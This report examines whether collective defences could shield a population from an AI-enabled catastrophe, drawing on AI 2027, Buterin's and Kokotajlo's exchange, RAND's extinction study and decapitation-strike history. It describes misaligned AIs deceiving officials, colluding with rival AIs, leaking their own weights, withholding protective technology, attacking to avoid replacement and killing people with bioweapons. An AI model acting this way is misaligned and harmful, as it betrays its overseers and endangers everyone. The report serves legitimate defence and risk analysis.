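# Could collective defences protect a population from an AI-enabled catastrophe? The preconditions and how to check them

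## The three preconditions and the debate they come from

Collective defences against an AI-enabled catastrophe are measures that protect a whole population, including people who have not prepared, from an attack that artificial intelligence (AI) plans, carries out or makes possible. Examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new pathogens, software without exploitable flaws and counter-drone systems. Together they can form a defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection arranged so that they do not all fail if one does. If a sensor misses a virus, an air filter may still slow its spread.

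A misaligned superintelligence would be the hardest opponent for such defences. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and an AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. People began to argue publicly about whether any defence could hold against one in 2025, after a group of forecasters published a story in which none did.

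### The race ending of *AI 2027*

That story was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), which describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

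The race ending begins at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose safety staff have found signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins over officials by giving better advice than any human lobbyist could. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they speed up its deployment into the military. The Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries open special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

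In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is meant to help both nations flourish, but it inherits the misaligned goals of its two predecessors and has no rival. By early 2030 it needs the land where people live for its factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

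AI 2027 places the killing very late in its story. It gives December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. By 2030, Consensus-1 has captured governments and media so fully that it gets permission for most of what it does.

### Buterin's complaint and Kokotajlo's answer

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) disputes the scenario's ending rather than its timeline. Vitalik Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a large blockchain, and has become an influential writer on technology. His main objection is that the leading AI in the scenario gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's own infographic, which shows cures for cancer and ageing, and even mind uploading, by 2029.

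He argues that a civilization that can do those things can also protect its air. He lists filters, ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, sensors that detect previously unseen viral sequences, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He thinks these could together cut airborne transmission ten- to twentyfold. He reasons that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings by then.

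Buterin's argument is conditional. If a forecaster gives one side AI superpowers, they should give them to the other side too. This can show that the scenario is lopsided, but not that any real society will build the defences. He admits that many of these measures look unrealistic for the present-day world on a short timeline. He still thinks a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

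Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he expects no such rival to exist. In his picture, which he concedes the published scenario does not spell out, the leading companies spend 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. Nearly all the wonderful technology of 2028 and 2029 then comes from the AIs of two power centres, and those AIs have made a deal with each other. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that if one protective technology stood in the way of a takeover, the allied AIs could fail to produce it or could produce a poor version.

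The two men are therefore closer than they first appear on whether defences could work if somebody independent built them. They disagree about whether anyone independent would exist. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, explores a more crowded race in which two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month. Competition helps at first, because a competitor's model gathers evidence against Agent-4 and the president orders Agent-4 shut down. But the two competitors merge, and the government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. Agent-4 has also let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it finds an ally in China's leading model. This is a story by interested parties and proves little, but it does suggest that the number of AI companies at the start of a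 crisis is a poor guide to how many independent ones will remain.

### The preconditions as Buterin states them

Buterin then considers an attacker that combines pathogens with other kinds of attack. The success of his countermeasures, he writes, rests on three preconditions:

1. Localized authority, human or AI, runs the world's physical security, including biological and anti-drone defence, and is "not all puppets of Consensus-1".
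2. Consensus-1 cannot hack the defences of all the other countries, cities or security zones and "zero them out immediately".
3. Consensus-1 does not control the global information environment to the point that "nobody wants to do the work to try to defend themselves".

This report calls the three preconditions local control, resistance to hacking and the will to defend. A localized authority here is a city, region or country that runs its own physical security and does not take orders from the attacker.

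Buterin thinks security could end up under local or central control. Some police forces today answer to a strong national command and others do not. Governments that have to rebuild their security for the AI era might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis company, or might choose local and open-source systems. He disagrees with pessimists, who tend to treat resistance to hacking and the will to defend as lost causes. He expects that developers will eventually use good bug-finding AI to remove the flaws in critical software before they release it. He also wants people, or at least the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions, to have a personal AI that guards against persuasion by checking what they are told. Kokotajlo objects that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

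Each precondition rules out only a total failure, in which every authority is a puppet, every defence is down at once, or nobody is willing to act. If one mid-sized country kept its independence, its sensors and its willingness to act while the rest of the world lost all of them, the three preconditions, read literally, would still hold, but most of humanity would have no protection. Buterin treats the preconditions as necessary, but they are not enough to show that a whole population is safe, which also depends on how many people the surviving defences would reach. Kokotajlo doubts that they are sufficient for a different reason. He accepts that they would prevent a single annihilating strike, but not that they would be enough to win the war that follows.

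Buterin attaches the preconditions especially to collective measures, the ones "needed to save more than a small community of hobbyists", because these depend on other people and on shared networks. A hobbyist with a sealed house, a stock of food and home-made filters needs no permission from an authority, no networked equipment and no agreement from the neighbours. The filters would keep running even if an attacker controlled the police, the networks and the news. But somebody has to operate a city's pathogen sensors, which send data over networks that an attacker may penetrate, and the public has to pay for them and act on the alarms.

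Buterin (2025) had already sketched collective defence in the January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He imagines a pandemic in 2042, narrated by someone with an immune condition. Air filtering has already cut transmission heavily. About 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive, which is enough for each case to infect fewer than one other person on average. The narrator takes extra care, but the outbreak disappears within two months because of what other people do.

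The hobbyists' independence gives them very little protection. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors in bunkers. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare, and pointed out that an attacker could keep a list of those who did.

### Defensive acceleration

The preconditions belong to a larger programme called "d/acc", which Buterin (2023) introduced in *My techno-optimism*. The name is a play on the accelerationist slogan "e/acc", and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Fortune (2023) described Buterin's essay as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but argued that AI required unique care.

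The core idea of Buterin's January 2025 essay is to build technologies that shift the balance between offence and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He argues that if people spread technology widely but neglect defence, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never steps down. If they build defences under central control, the centre may itself become the danger. If they try to stop progress altogether, they give up large benefits, and whoever cheats on the agreement gets ahead. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

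All of this reflects a fear of concentrated power. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said he took seriously both the case that AI might kill everyone and the case that it might create a totalitarian world government. Local control is a response to both risks. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at perhaps 8 or 9%.

The January essay also pairs three routes to an AI takeover with three defences: cyber-defence against an AI that hacks computers, biological defence against one that creates a super-plague, and information defence against one that persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other. In the preconditions, which came six months later, hacking and persuasion are instead ways to strip a population of its protection against the plague.

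The criticism of the 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence may be only about six years away, too soon for most of the defences to be ready. He responded with two ways of buying time. Legal liability would give users, suppliers and developers of AI a reason to be careful, and controls built into industrial AI hardware would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He called both stopgaps. The July reply also supports slowing down superintelligent AI, so his approach combines defensive acceleration with restraint. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) continues the theme with a discussion of "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety without removing individual freedom.

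### Three kinds of attacker

Buterin wrote the preconditions with Consensus-1 in mind, but a society could also face other attackers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) groups experts' worries into two broad paths: humans losing control of very powerful AI, and humans using it as a weapon. Those using it as a weapon may be a government or a handful of individuals, and the difference matters for defence. In a survey reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far below the loss of a population.

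Against a misaligned AI, local control and the will to defend matter most. An AI that already runs a country's security and advises its ministers does not need to hack anything. In *AI 2027*, armies and officials adopt the AI because it is useful, and they never resist it. Resistance to hacking becomes decisive only where some authority has stayed outside the AI's influence.

A hostile foreign state begins from a weaker position because another country's police and health services do not take its orders, so its best way to attack them is through their computers. In the mid-2027 chapters of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, American officials worry that a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Resistance to hacking therefore matters most against a foreign state. If a state turns its AI on its own people, it already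 commands the defences that should protect them, and protection depends on local authorities that can refuse its orders. Buterin names "military-adjacent actors" as the primary source of risk and expects them to seek exemptions from any treaty on AI hardware.

A small group using AI may gain a weapon, but it commands no police force and controls no country's media. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the falling price of weapons-capable AI, argues that even human-level assistance could let non-state actors acquire biological, chemical or cyber weapons of mass destruction. In the chapters that Manuel reposted, the government sees a significant chance that terrorists could destroy civilization if they obtained the weights of one OpenBrain model, the files that make it run. The will to defend matters most against such a group, although ordinary neglect threatens that will more than propaganda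 does. Local control is largely present already, and a few people would find it very hard to disable every country's defences at once. The danger is that nobody has built the defences, or that they cover too few people.

The categories can overlap. In the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 leaks its own weights online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen nations. A government that believes it is using the AI against its rivals may be giving the AI a base. A defence that works against terrorists may not work against an AI with a government's support.

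### The order of the checks

Anyone judging a society's defences first has to decide what would count as success, because a system that survives an opening strike may still lose a war. The next check is whether the layers are independent, since a shared flaw would make a separate pass mark for each layer misleading. The physical layers come next, starting with the biological defences, then the power, water and communications that keep them working, then the counter-drone systems that would have to protect anyone who survives the pathogens. Two checks then cover the people and machines behind the equipment. The first is who controls the defences and how far their AI lags behind the attacker's, and the second is whether the public will want the defences, pay for them and finish them in time. The last check is whether the defenders could sustain a long war, because that matters only if the population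 is still alive and still controls its own defences.

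## Decide what success means: surviving a first strike or winning the war

Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree partly because "success" can mean two things. Weak success means the attacker cannot win with a single decapitating strike, a sudden attack that removes a society's ability to respond. Strong success means the attacker does not win the war. Kokotajlo thinks the three preconditions could secure only weak success, because strong success would also require beating an army supplied by the factories of both the United States and China.

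He also concedes that a real attack would probably be less clean than the one in *AI 2027*. He can imagine something closer to a drawn-out war, because history is usually messy and his team was under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He is still not hopeful. If the world's first superintelligence is misaligned, and both its developer and the American government trust it, he expects it to be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position. A society that achieves only weak success should therefore expect a prolonged conflict, whose outcome will depend heavily on the society's condition when it begins.

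### A scale of outcomes

Weak success doesn't specify how many people survive. A strike could kill nine people in ten and still count as weak success if the surviving soldiers kept fighting the war. A finer scale has four outcomes, and different defences matter for each.

| Outcome | What it means | Defences that matter most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people survive | A few thousand people somewhere can feed themselves and raise children | Distance, isolation, shelters, stored food | The attacker hunts them down, or a later disaster kills them |
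| Most of the population survives | Most people, living in ordinary homes, get through the attack and the months after it | Clean air, early detection of pathogens, medical care, water, power and food supply | The attacker takes control of a living population |
| Institutions keep working | Authorities can still make decisions, and people still carry them out | Succession rules, delegated command, secure software, local communications | The authorities protect themselves and few others, or they lose a long war |
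| The attacker loses | The attacker can no longer threaten the population | Weapons, factories, allies, AI close to the attacker's level | The victory costs so many lives that little remains to protect |

A society can reach one of these outcomes without reaching the one above it in the table. A government in a bunker may go on issuing orders after most of its citizens have died. People can also outlive their government for a while, but large numbers of them are unlikely to survive many months without institutions to organize the pumps, food deliveries and hospitals that a city needs.

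The lowest reasonable standard for protecting a whole population combines the two middle outcomes: most people survive, and enough institutions work to keep them alive. Buterin's filters and sensors help people survive, while local control and resistance to hacking mainly help institutions keep working. None of these defences would defeat the attacker, so a population that meets this standard but faces a stronger enemy is safe only while that enemy holds back.

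### What killing everyone would require

The bottom of the scale is the easiest to study with numbers. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try, and counted only the death of the entire species.

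The team examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to do so with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone directly or to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even bombing the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

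Pathogens came closer. The team thought a combination of them could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

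A disease that infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. But if 1% of people avoided infection altogether, 80 million would survive however lethal the disease was, which is why isolation matters so much.

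The report called only the climate route a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. However, the report found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

The team concluded that on any of these routes, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection, and keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is a serious obstacle today, because the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would stop as their workers died. It would not have been an obstacle for Consensus-1, which had robot factories before it attacked. RAND's findings are therefore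 more reassuring about an AI that strikes early than about one that has had years to build.

The report also concedes that a capable attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. A small group of survivors could also die out in the next natural disaster, because it would have lost most of what makes humanity resilient.

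A deeper objection is that an attacker can win without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, made this case in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The comparison is rough because it leaves out soldiers who had died in the preceding days, but the share would still be tiny with them included. The group argues that once an AI has control, it can take as long as it likes to do whatever it wants next. The Dutch government had escaped to London and stayed in the war, but although it kept its institutions for five years, it could not protect its people at home.

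The group also complains that RAND had no reason to expect a superintelligence to limit itself to three methods. A commenter replied that even a very clever AI has a limited set of physical tools, and that critics should name a better one. Both points have some force, but neither changes what a city or country can learn from the study, which tested for survival of the species, the lowest outcome on the scale. A nuclear war that RAND counts as survivable would still be, in Vermeer's word, "cataclysmic", and most of a given population could die in it.

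### What happens when attackers kill a leadership

A real decapitating strike would more likely target a society's ability to decide and respond than every person in it. Political scientists and military historians have a good deal of evidence about such attacks, and most of it is discouraging for the attacker.

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) examined more than 30 air campaigns. As Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* summarizes it, Pape compared four ways of coercing an enemy from the air: punishing it, threatening worse to come, killing its leaders, and denying it any workable plan for winning. Denial had by far the best record. Pape (2026) argued in an opinion article that killing leaders in nationalist conflicts often succeeds tactically but fails strategically. He cited the Russian strike that killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996. Four months later, Chechen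 fighters retook their capital and Russia agreed to withdraw.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan found in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) that militant groups with a bureaucracy and popular support tend to survive attacks on their leaders. States usually have more of both.

The largest recent test came on 28 February 2026, when Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in a daytime strike on Tehran. *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026) reports that the United States supplied his location and that within hours Israel's defence minister had authorized the army to kill other senior officials. The opening attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to O'Neill's *The War in Iran*, the reasoning was that killing enough of the leadership would either break apart the structure beneath it or weaken that structure enough for an uprising to bring it down.

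Neither had happened five months later. Two days after the strike, The Irish Times (2026) expected new leaders but no major change in the regime. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, reported within three weeks that Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him and that the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, had tightened their hold on power. By August the Strait of Hormuz was closed to shipping and Iran was retaliating across the region, even though American aircraft controlled its skies. Just Security argues that killing the supreme leader on the first night used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining began, and showed the regime that its survival was at stake, which gave it a reason to endure almost anything.

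Decapitation does work against some targets. American air force doctrine holds that it is most effective against a single charismatic ruler who is hard to replace, or a rigid hierarchy whose next leaders are easy to find. *Warden's Five Rings and Regime Change in Iran* (2026), published by the US Army War College's War Room, similarly distinguishes fragile states from robust ones. In a fragile state, the security forces have little loyalty, subordinates cannot take the initiative and nobody has organized a succession. Iran's security forces, by contrast, have units in every city and rural district that can act locally.

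The Soviet Union is an older example of a state that outlived its ruler. Stalin dominated it completely, but the system survived his death in 1953. *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) attributes this to the depth of Communist Party institutions. The same article argues that killing a democratic leader does not threaten the regime, but may end a policy that depended on that leader's authority. If a country's defence programme depends on one determined minister, an AI attack that killed the minister could end the programme even if the country's constitution survived.

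An attacker may also want less than collapse. The John Quincy Adams Society's *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (2026) argues that Washington, encouraged by its recent capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, was trying to manage the Iranian regime and force concessions from it. These are early assessments of a continuing war, some of them by its critics, but they agree that the Iranian state kept fighting after it lost its leader.

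### Delegated command and continuity of government

Continuity of government is the planning that lets a state keep making lawful decisions after it loses its leaders or its capital. It starts with a list of successors that everyone knows in advance. Planners keep some successors apart so that one strike cannot kill them all. The United States, for example, keeps one cabinet member away from the president's annual address to Congress. The successors also need somewhere to work, copies of essential records and a way to reach the people who will carry out their orders.

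Delegated command covers the case where nobody can reach the centre. Leaders give subordinates authority beforehand, with instructions on when to use it. Each British prime minister, for example, writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open them only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government.

The civilian equivalent matters more for protecting a population. If a city's pathogen sensors raise an alarm while the national health ministry is silent, someone local must have the authority to close stations, hand out masks and tell people to stay at home. One check is to suppose that a ministry stops answering for three days and ask each city which protective measures would continue. If none would continue without orders from the capital, the society is vulnerable to a decapitating strike, however good its equipment is.

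Delegating authority creates risks. A commander who hears nothing must judge whether the government has been destroyed or communications have failed, and an attacker who controls the network can cause the silence. An AI that can imitate a minister's voice could also issue orders on behalf of a government that no longer exists. Spreading authority gives an attacker more people to deceive or blackmail. Planners can reduce these dangers by freely delegating protective powers, such as closing a station, while keeping tight control over weapons.

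### How far the human cases carry over to an AI

In all the human cases, the attackers killed leaders and struck military sites but left alive a society that could supply new leaders. A pathogen that infects a minister may also infect the deputy, the deputy's staff and the engineers at the power station. Succession rules therefore help against an AI only if the biological defences keep enough people alive to use them.

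The human attackers also struggled to follow up their first strikes. Bombs, aircraft and crews run short, so the shock of the first night fades and the defender has time to adapt. Just Security notes that no force was in place to exploit the initial confusion in Iran. In Iraq in 2003, early strikes on the leadership and security infrastructure helped because an invading army was ready to move against the Republican Guard. An AI with a large robot army would be closer to the invaders' position in Iraq. In one exercise, RAND assumed an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems, which it could use to continue a conflict after the first day.

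Popular resolve may not carry over well either. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, argues that bombing has reliably produced solidarity for a century, even among people who fear their own rulers. But those people knew an outside enemy was attacking them. When an illness spreads, it is not obvious who caused it, and an AI that shapes the news could blame a neighbouring country.

An AI's motives for killing leaders would also differ from a government's. James Walsh, a scholar of political violence cited in the Miami Herald, suggests that governments like targeted killing partly because they can present a named person's death as progress. An AI has no voters to impress, so it would have less reason to attempt a decapitation that it did not expect to work. Governments have also often spared enemy leaders so that somebody remains to make peace, but an AI that wants land for its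 factories does not need a peace treaty.

The advantage of spreading out authority seems likely to carry over to AI-enabled attacks. Any attacker has to find the people and machines that can act, reach them all in a short time and prevent others from taking over. More intelligence makes the search easier, but a thousand cities that can each run their own defences are still a much larger task than one capital. The record from Chechnya to Iran supports some confidence in weak success if most people survive the opening attack, but not comparable confidence in strong success against an enemy that can replace its losses faster than the defenders can.

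### Whether a high chance of partial failure deters

Buterin hopes that defences would also deter an attack, but this hope applies only to an AI with a powerful position to lose. A short calculation shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose the attacker thinks it has a chance p of success. Victory is worth V to it, failure is worth F, and continued peace is worth S. Attacking is worth pV + (1 − p)F on average, and the attacker prefers it to peace when that is greater than S. Rearranged, it attacks when

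p > (S − F) / (V − F).

The table sets the value of victory at 100. The other values are illustrations, since nobody knows how to measure what an AI wants.

| Attacker | Value of peace (S) | Value of failure (F) | Attacks if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-placed AI | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| An AI that expects its developers to replace it | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| An AI that expects deletion whatever it does | 0 | 0 | 0% |
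| A well-placed AI that could still win the war after a failed strike | 80 | 70 | 33% |

Defences that cut the chance of a successful strike from 95% to 50% would deter only the first AI in the table.

The last row is a problem for Buterin's argument because it concerns the kind of AI he had in mind. The risk that a strike will partly fail deters an attacker only if partial failure would be bad for it. If the attacker has a robot army and expects to win the messy war that follows, it loses little from a botched first strike. How much weak success deters an attacker therefore depends on the defenders' prospects in a long war. Buterin's claim is sound where the AI would lose its position if the strike failed, for instance because other powers could then unite and shut it down.

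An AI that expects to be replaced may act before it is sure of winning. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that a model that knows its developers will replace it within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". This is close to the third row, where any chance at all is enough. The situation is plausible because AI companies replace their models often, but it requires a model that cares about its own survival or about goals its successor would not share.

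Barten and Martin add that an AI might misjudge its chances. The p in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, so an overconfident AI may attack even when its real prospects are poor. Secret defences don't deter an attacker because they don't change its estimate.

Defenders could also try to make peace more valuable to an AI. If an AI that expected to be replaced could count on something worth 50 to it, such as continued operation or resources of its own, its threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. Commenters on Kokotajlo's post discussed such bargains. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor verify that it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. His objection applies most strongly to an AI that is far superior to everyone else. A weaker AI that still needs people and could lose has more reason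 to keep a deal.

Timing complicates deterrence further, because peace includes the option of attacking later. Suppose an AI values lasting peace at 60, on a scale where a successful attack is worth 100 and a failed one 0. It has a 70% chance of success today and expects 90% next year, so it waits. Then it learns that a programme of filters and sensors will reduce its chance to 30% by next year. Waiting is now worth only the 60 from peace, while attacking at once is worth 70. A slow and well-publicized programme could therefore prompt an earlier attack. Defenders can avoid this by finishing the work before any AI has a serious chance of success, or by installing the most important layers quickly.

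An AI that gambles on an early attack would probably be weaker than Consensus-1. Barten and Martin expect it to use what already exists: cyberattacks on power and finance, known pathogens, blackmail and sabotage of industrial plants. It would have no robot army to follow up its first strike, and it would still depend on human workers for electricity. Deterrence is least likely to work against such an attacker, but good defences have a realistic chance of beating it. An AI with its own factories and army has more to lose, so it might be deterred, but a society would have much less hope of defeating it if it attacked anyway.

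## Check whether the layers of defence are independent

A city's air filters, pathogen sensors, mask stocks and counter-drone unit may each pass inspection and still all fail on the same day. The likelihood of this depends on what the layers have in common, and on whether an attacker has to get through all of them or can choose just one to get through.

### Three places to stop a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort defences by when they act. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does. They write the chance that a given risk leads to extinction as

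p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves p. Cutting c from 50% to 40% therefore helps less than cutting e from 2% to 1%, although the first change looks ten times larger. Since the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, they recommend that a large budget cover all three.

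In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply a similar scheme to AI risks, including those short of extinction. They assume that a dangerous AI capability already exists and has spread, and ask what a society can still do. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, for instance, avoidance includes spotting intruders early, defence includes using AI to find and patch flaws, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

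Both schemes help reveal gaps, such as when a city has spent everything on preventing an attack and nothing on recovering from one. They also help expose steps that have been mistaken for separate layers. For example, a sensor that detects a virus, an official who orders people to stay at home and a public that obeys are three steps of one layer, because all three must work for it to protect anyone. If each step works 90% of the time, the sequence works only about 73% of the time.

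### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a society has three layers of defence, any one of which would stop an attack if it worked, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. This shared cause occurs 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Each layer also fails independently 9% of the time, so all three fail this way at once 0.09³ = 0.07% of the time. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the first figure.

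Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. The estimate here uses the beta-factor model from nuclear safety, in which beta (β) is the share of failures that have a common cause. If each of n layers fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is roughly βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. The table uses q = 10%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All of three layers fail | All of six layers fail |
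|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If a tenth or more of failures have a common cause, doubling the number of layers adds almost no protection. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had a dozen or so backup generators in 2011, but most of them, or their electrical equipment, were where the tsunami could flood them, so more generators in the same places would not have helped.

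Engineers estimate beta from accident records. Unlike an accident, an intelligent attacker looks for weaknesses the layers share, so this estimate will probably be too low. If all the layers run the same software and the attacker has a 40% chance of finding a fatal flaw in it, the whole defence has at least a 40% chance of failing, however well each layer did in ordinary tests.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because nobody knows how capable the attacker will be. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an ordinary attacker, who beats each layer 2% of the time, and a 10% chance of a far more capable one, who beats each layer 82% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average, but all three fail together 5.5% of the time, nearly always against the more capable attacker.

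The formula p = c × g × e is still correct here because g and e are conditional probabilities. They describe how a layer performs against an attack that has already got past the earlier ones. In the example, the second layer fails 10% of the time overall, but 68% of the time once the first has failed. Using a layer's overall failure rate in the formula would be a mistake.

### Finding the shared causes

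Some of the likeliest common causes are easy to overlook because they save money in normal times:

- The same AI supplier. If one company's model reads the sensor data, directs the interceptor drones and advises the health ministry, one hidden flaw or one disloyal model affects all three. A second supplier helps less if both have built on the same underlying model, or if their AIs collude.
- The same software. A single faulty update can stop thousands of organisations at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes "defensive monoculture" among the problems it examines in finance.
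- The same power supply. Fans, germicidal lamps, sensors and radar all stop without electricity.
- The same command. An office that has to approve every protective measure is a shared weakness as well as a target for a decapitating strike.
- The same people and parts. A pathogen may infect the technicians who maintain every layer, and one factory may make the only spare filters.

A planner can look for shared dependencies by listing everything each layer needs to run for a week and marking whatever appears on several lists. The planner then switches off a marked item in a drill, because written lists often leave something out. Such a drill might catch a problem like the one Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe, where the plan for a power cut exists only on computers.

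One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recount how a terrorist attack at another airport diverted planes to Tenerife in 1977. The congestion there kept aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two airliners collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Defences can also interfere with each other. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, may slow the spread of a disease but delay research on a treatment. The three researchers acknowledge that their formula leaves out such interactions.

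Two different sensor networks need two sets of spare parts and two trained teams. If either network can issue orders to the whole city, adding the second also gives an attacker another way in. Using separate suppliers therefore adds protection only if one system keeps working when the other fails or is captured.

### When one victory is enough

Barten and Martin use the "Swiss cheese" picture of defence, in which every slice has holes but few holes go all the way through the stack. But under their "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in just one domain and that win is sufficient for a takeover. In their example, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again, a sequence that even excellent air filters would not interrupt.

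The objection concerns the difference between layers on one route and separate routes. An attacker has to beat every layer on a route, so if the layers are independent, their failure rates multiply. But the attacker can choose between routes, so a society is only as safe as its least protected route. Suppose three layers guard against pathogens and each fails 10% of the time, two guard against drones and each fails 20% of the time, and one guards against persuasion and fails 30% of the time. If the layers are independent, attacks by these routes succeed 0.1%, 4% and 30% of the time, respectively. A well-informed attacker would choose persuasion, and adding a fourth layer against pathogens would leave the attacker's chance of success at 30%.

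*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on war between advanced AIs, gives the general reason for pessimism, which is that an attacker can choose any avenue of attack, while the defender has to fight on the one chosen. Even if defenders are ahead on every avenue today, new technology may soon open another. A footnote records a reader's counter-examples. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to defeat it, and German submarines in the First World War severely disrupted Allied shipping without winning the war. The essay's partial answer is that conquerors usually want to keep what they take. Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. These cases are therefore less reassuring about an AI that has no use for the people living on the land it wants.

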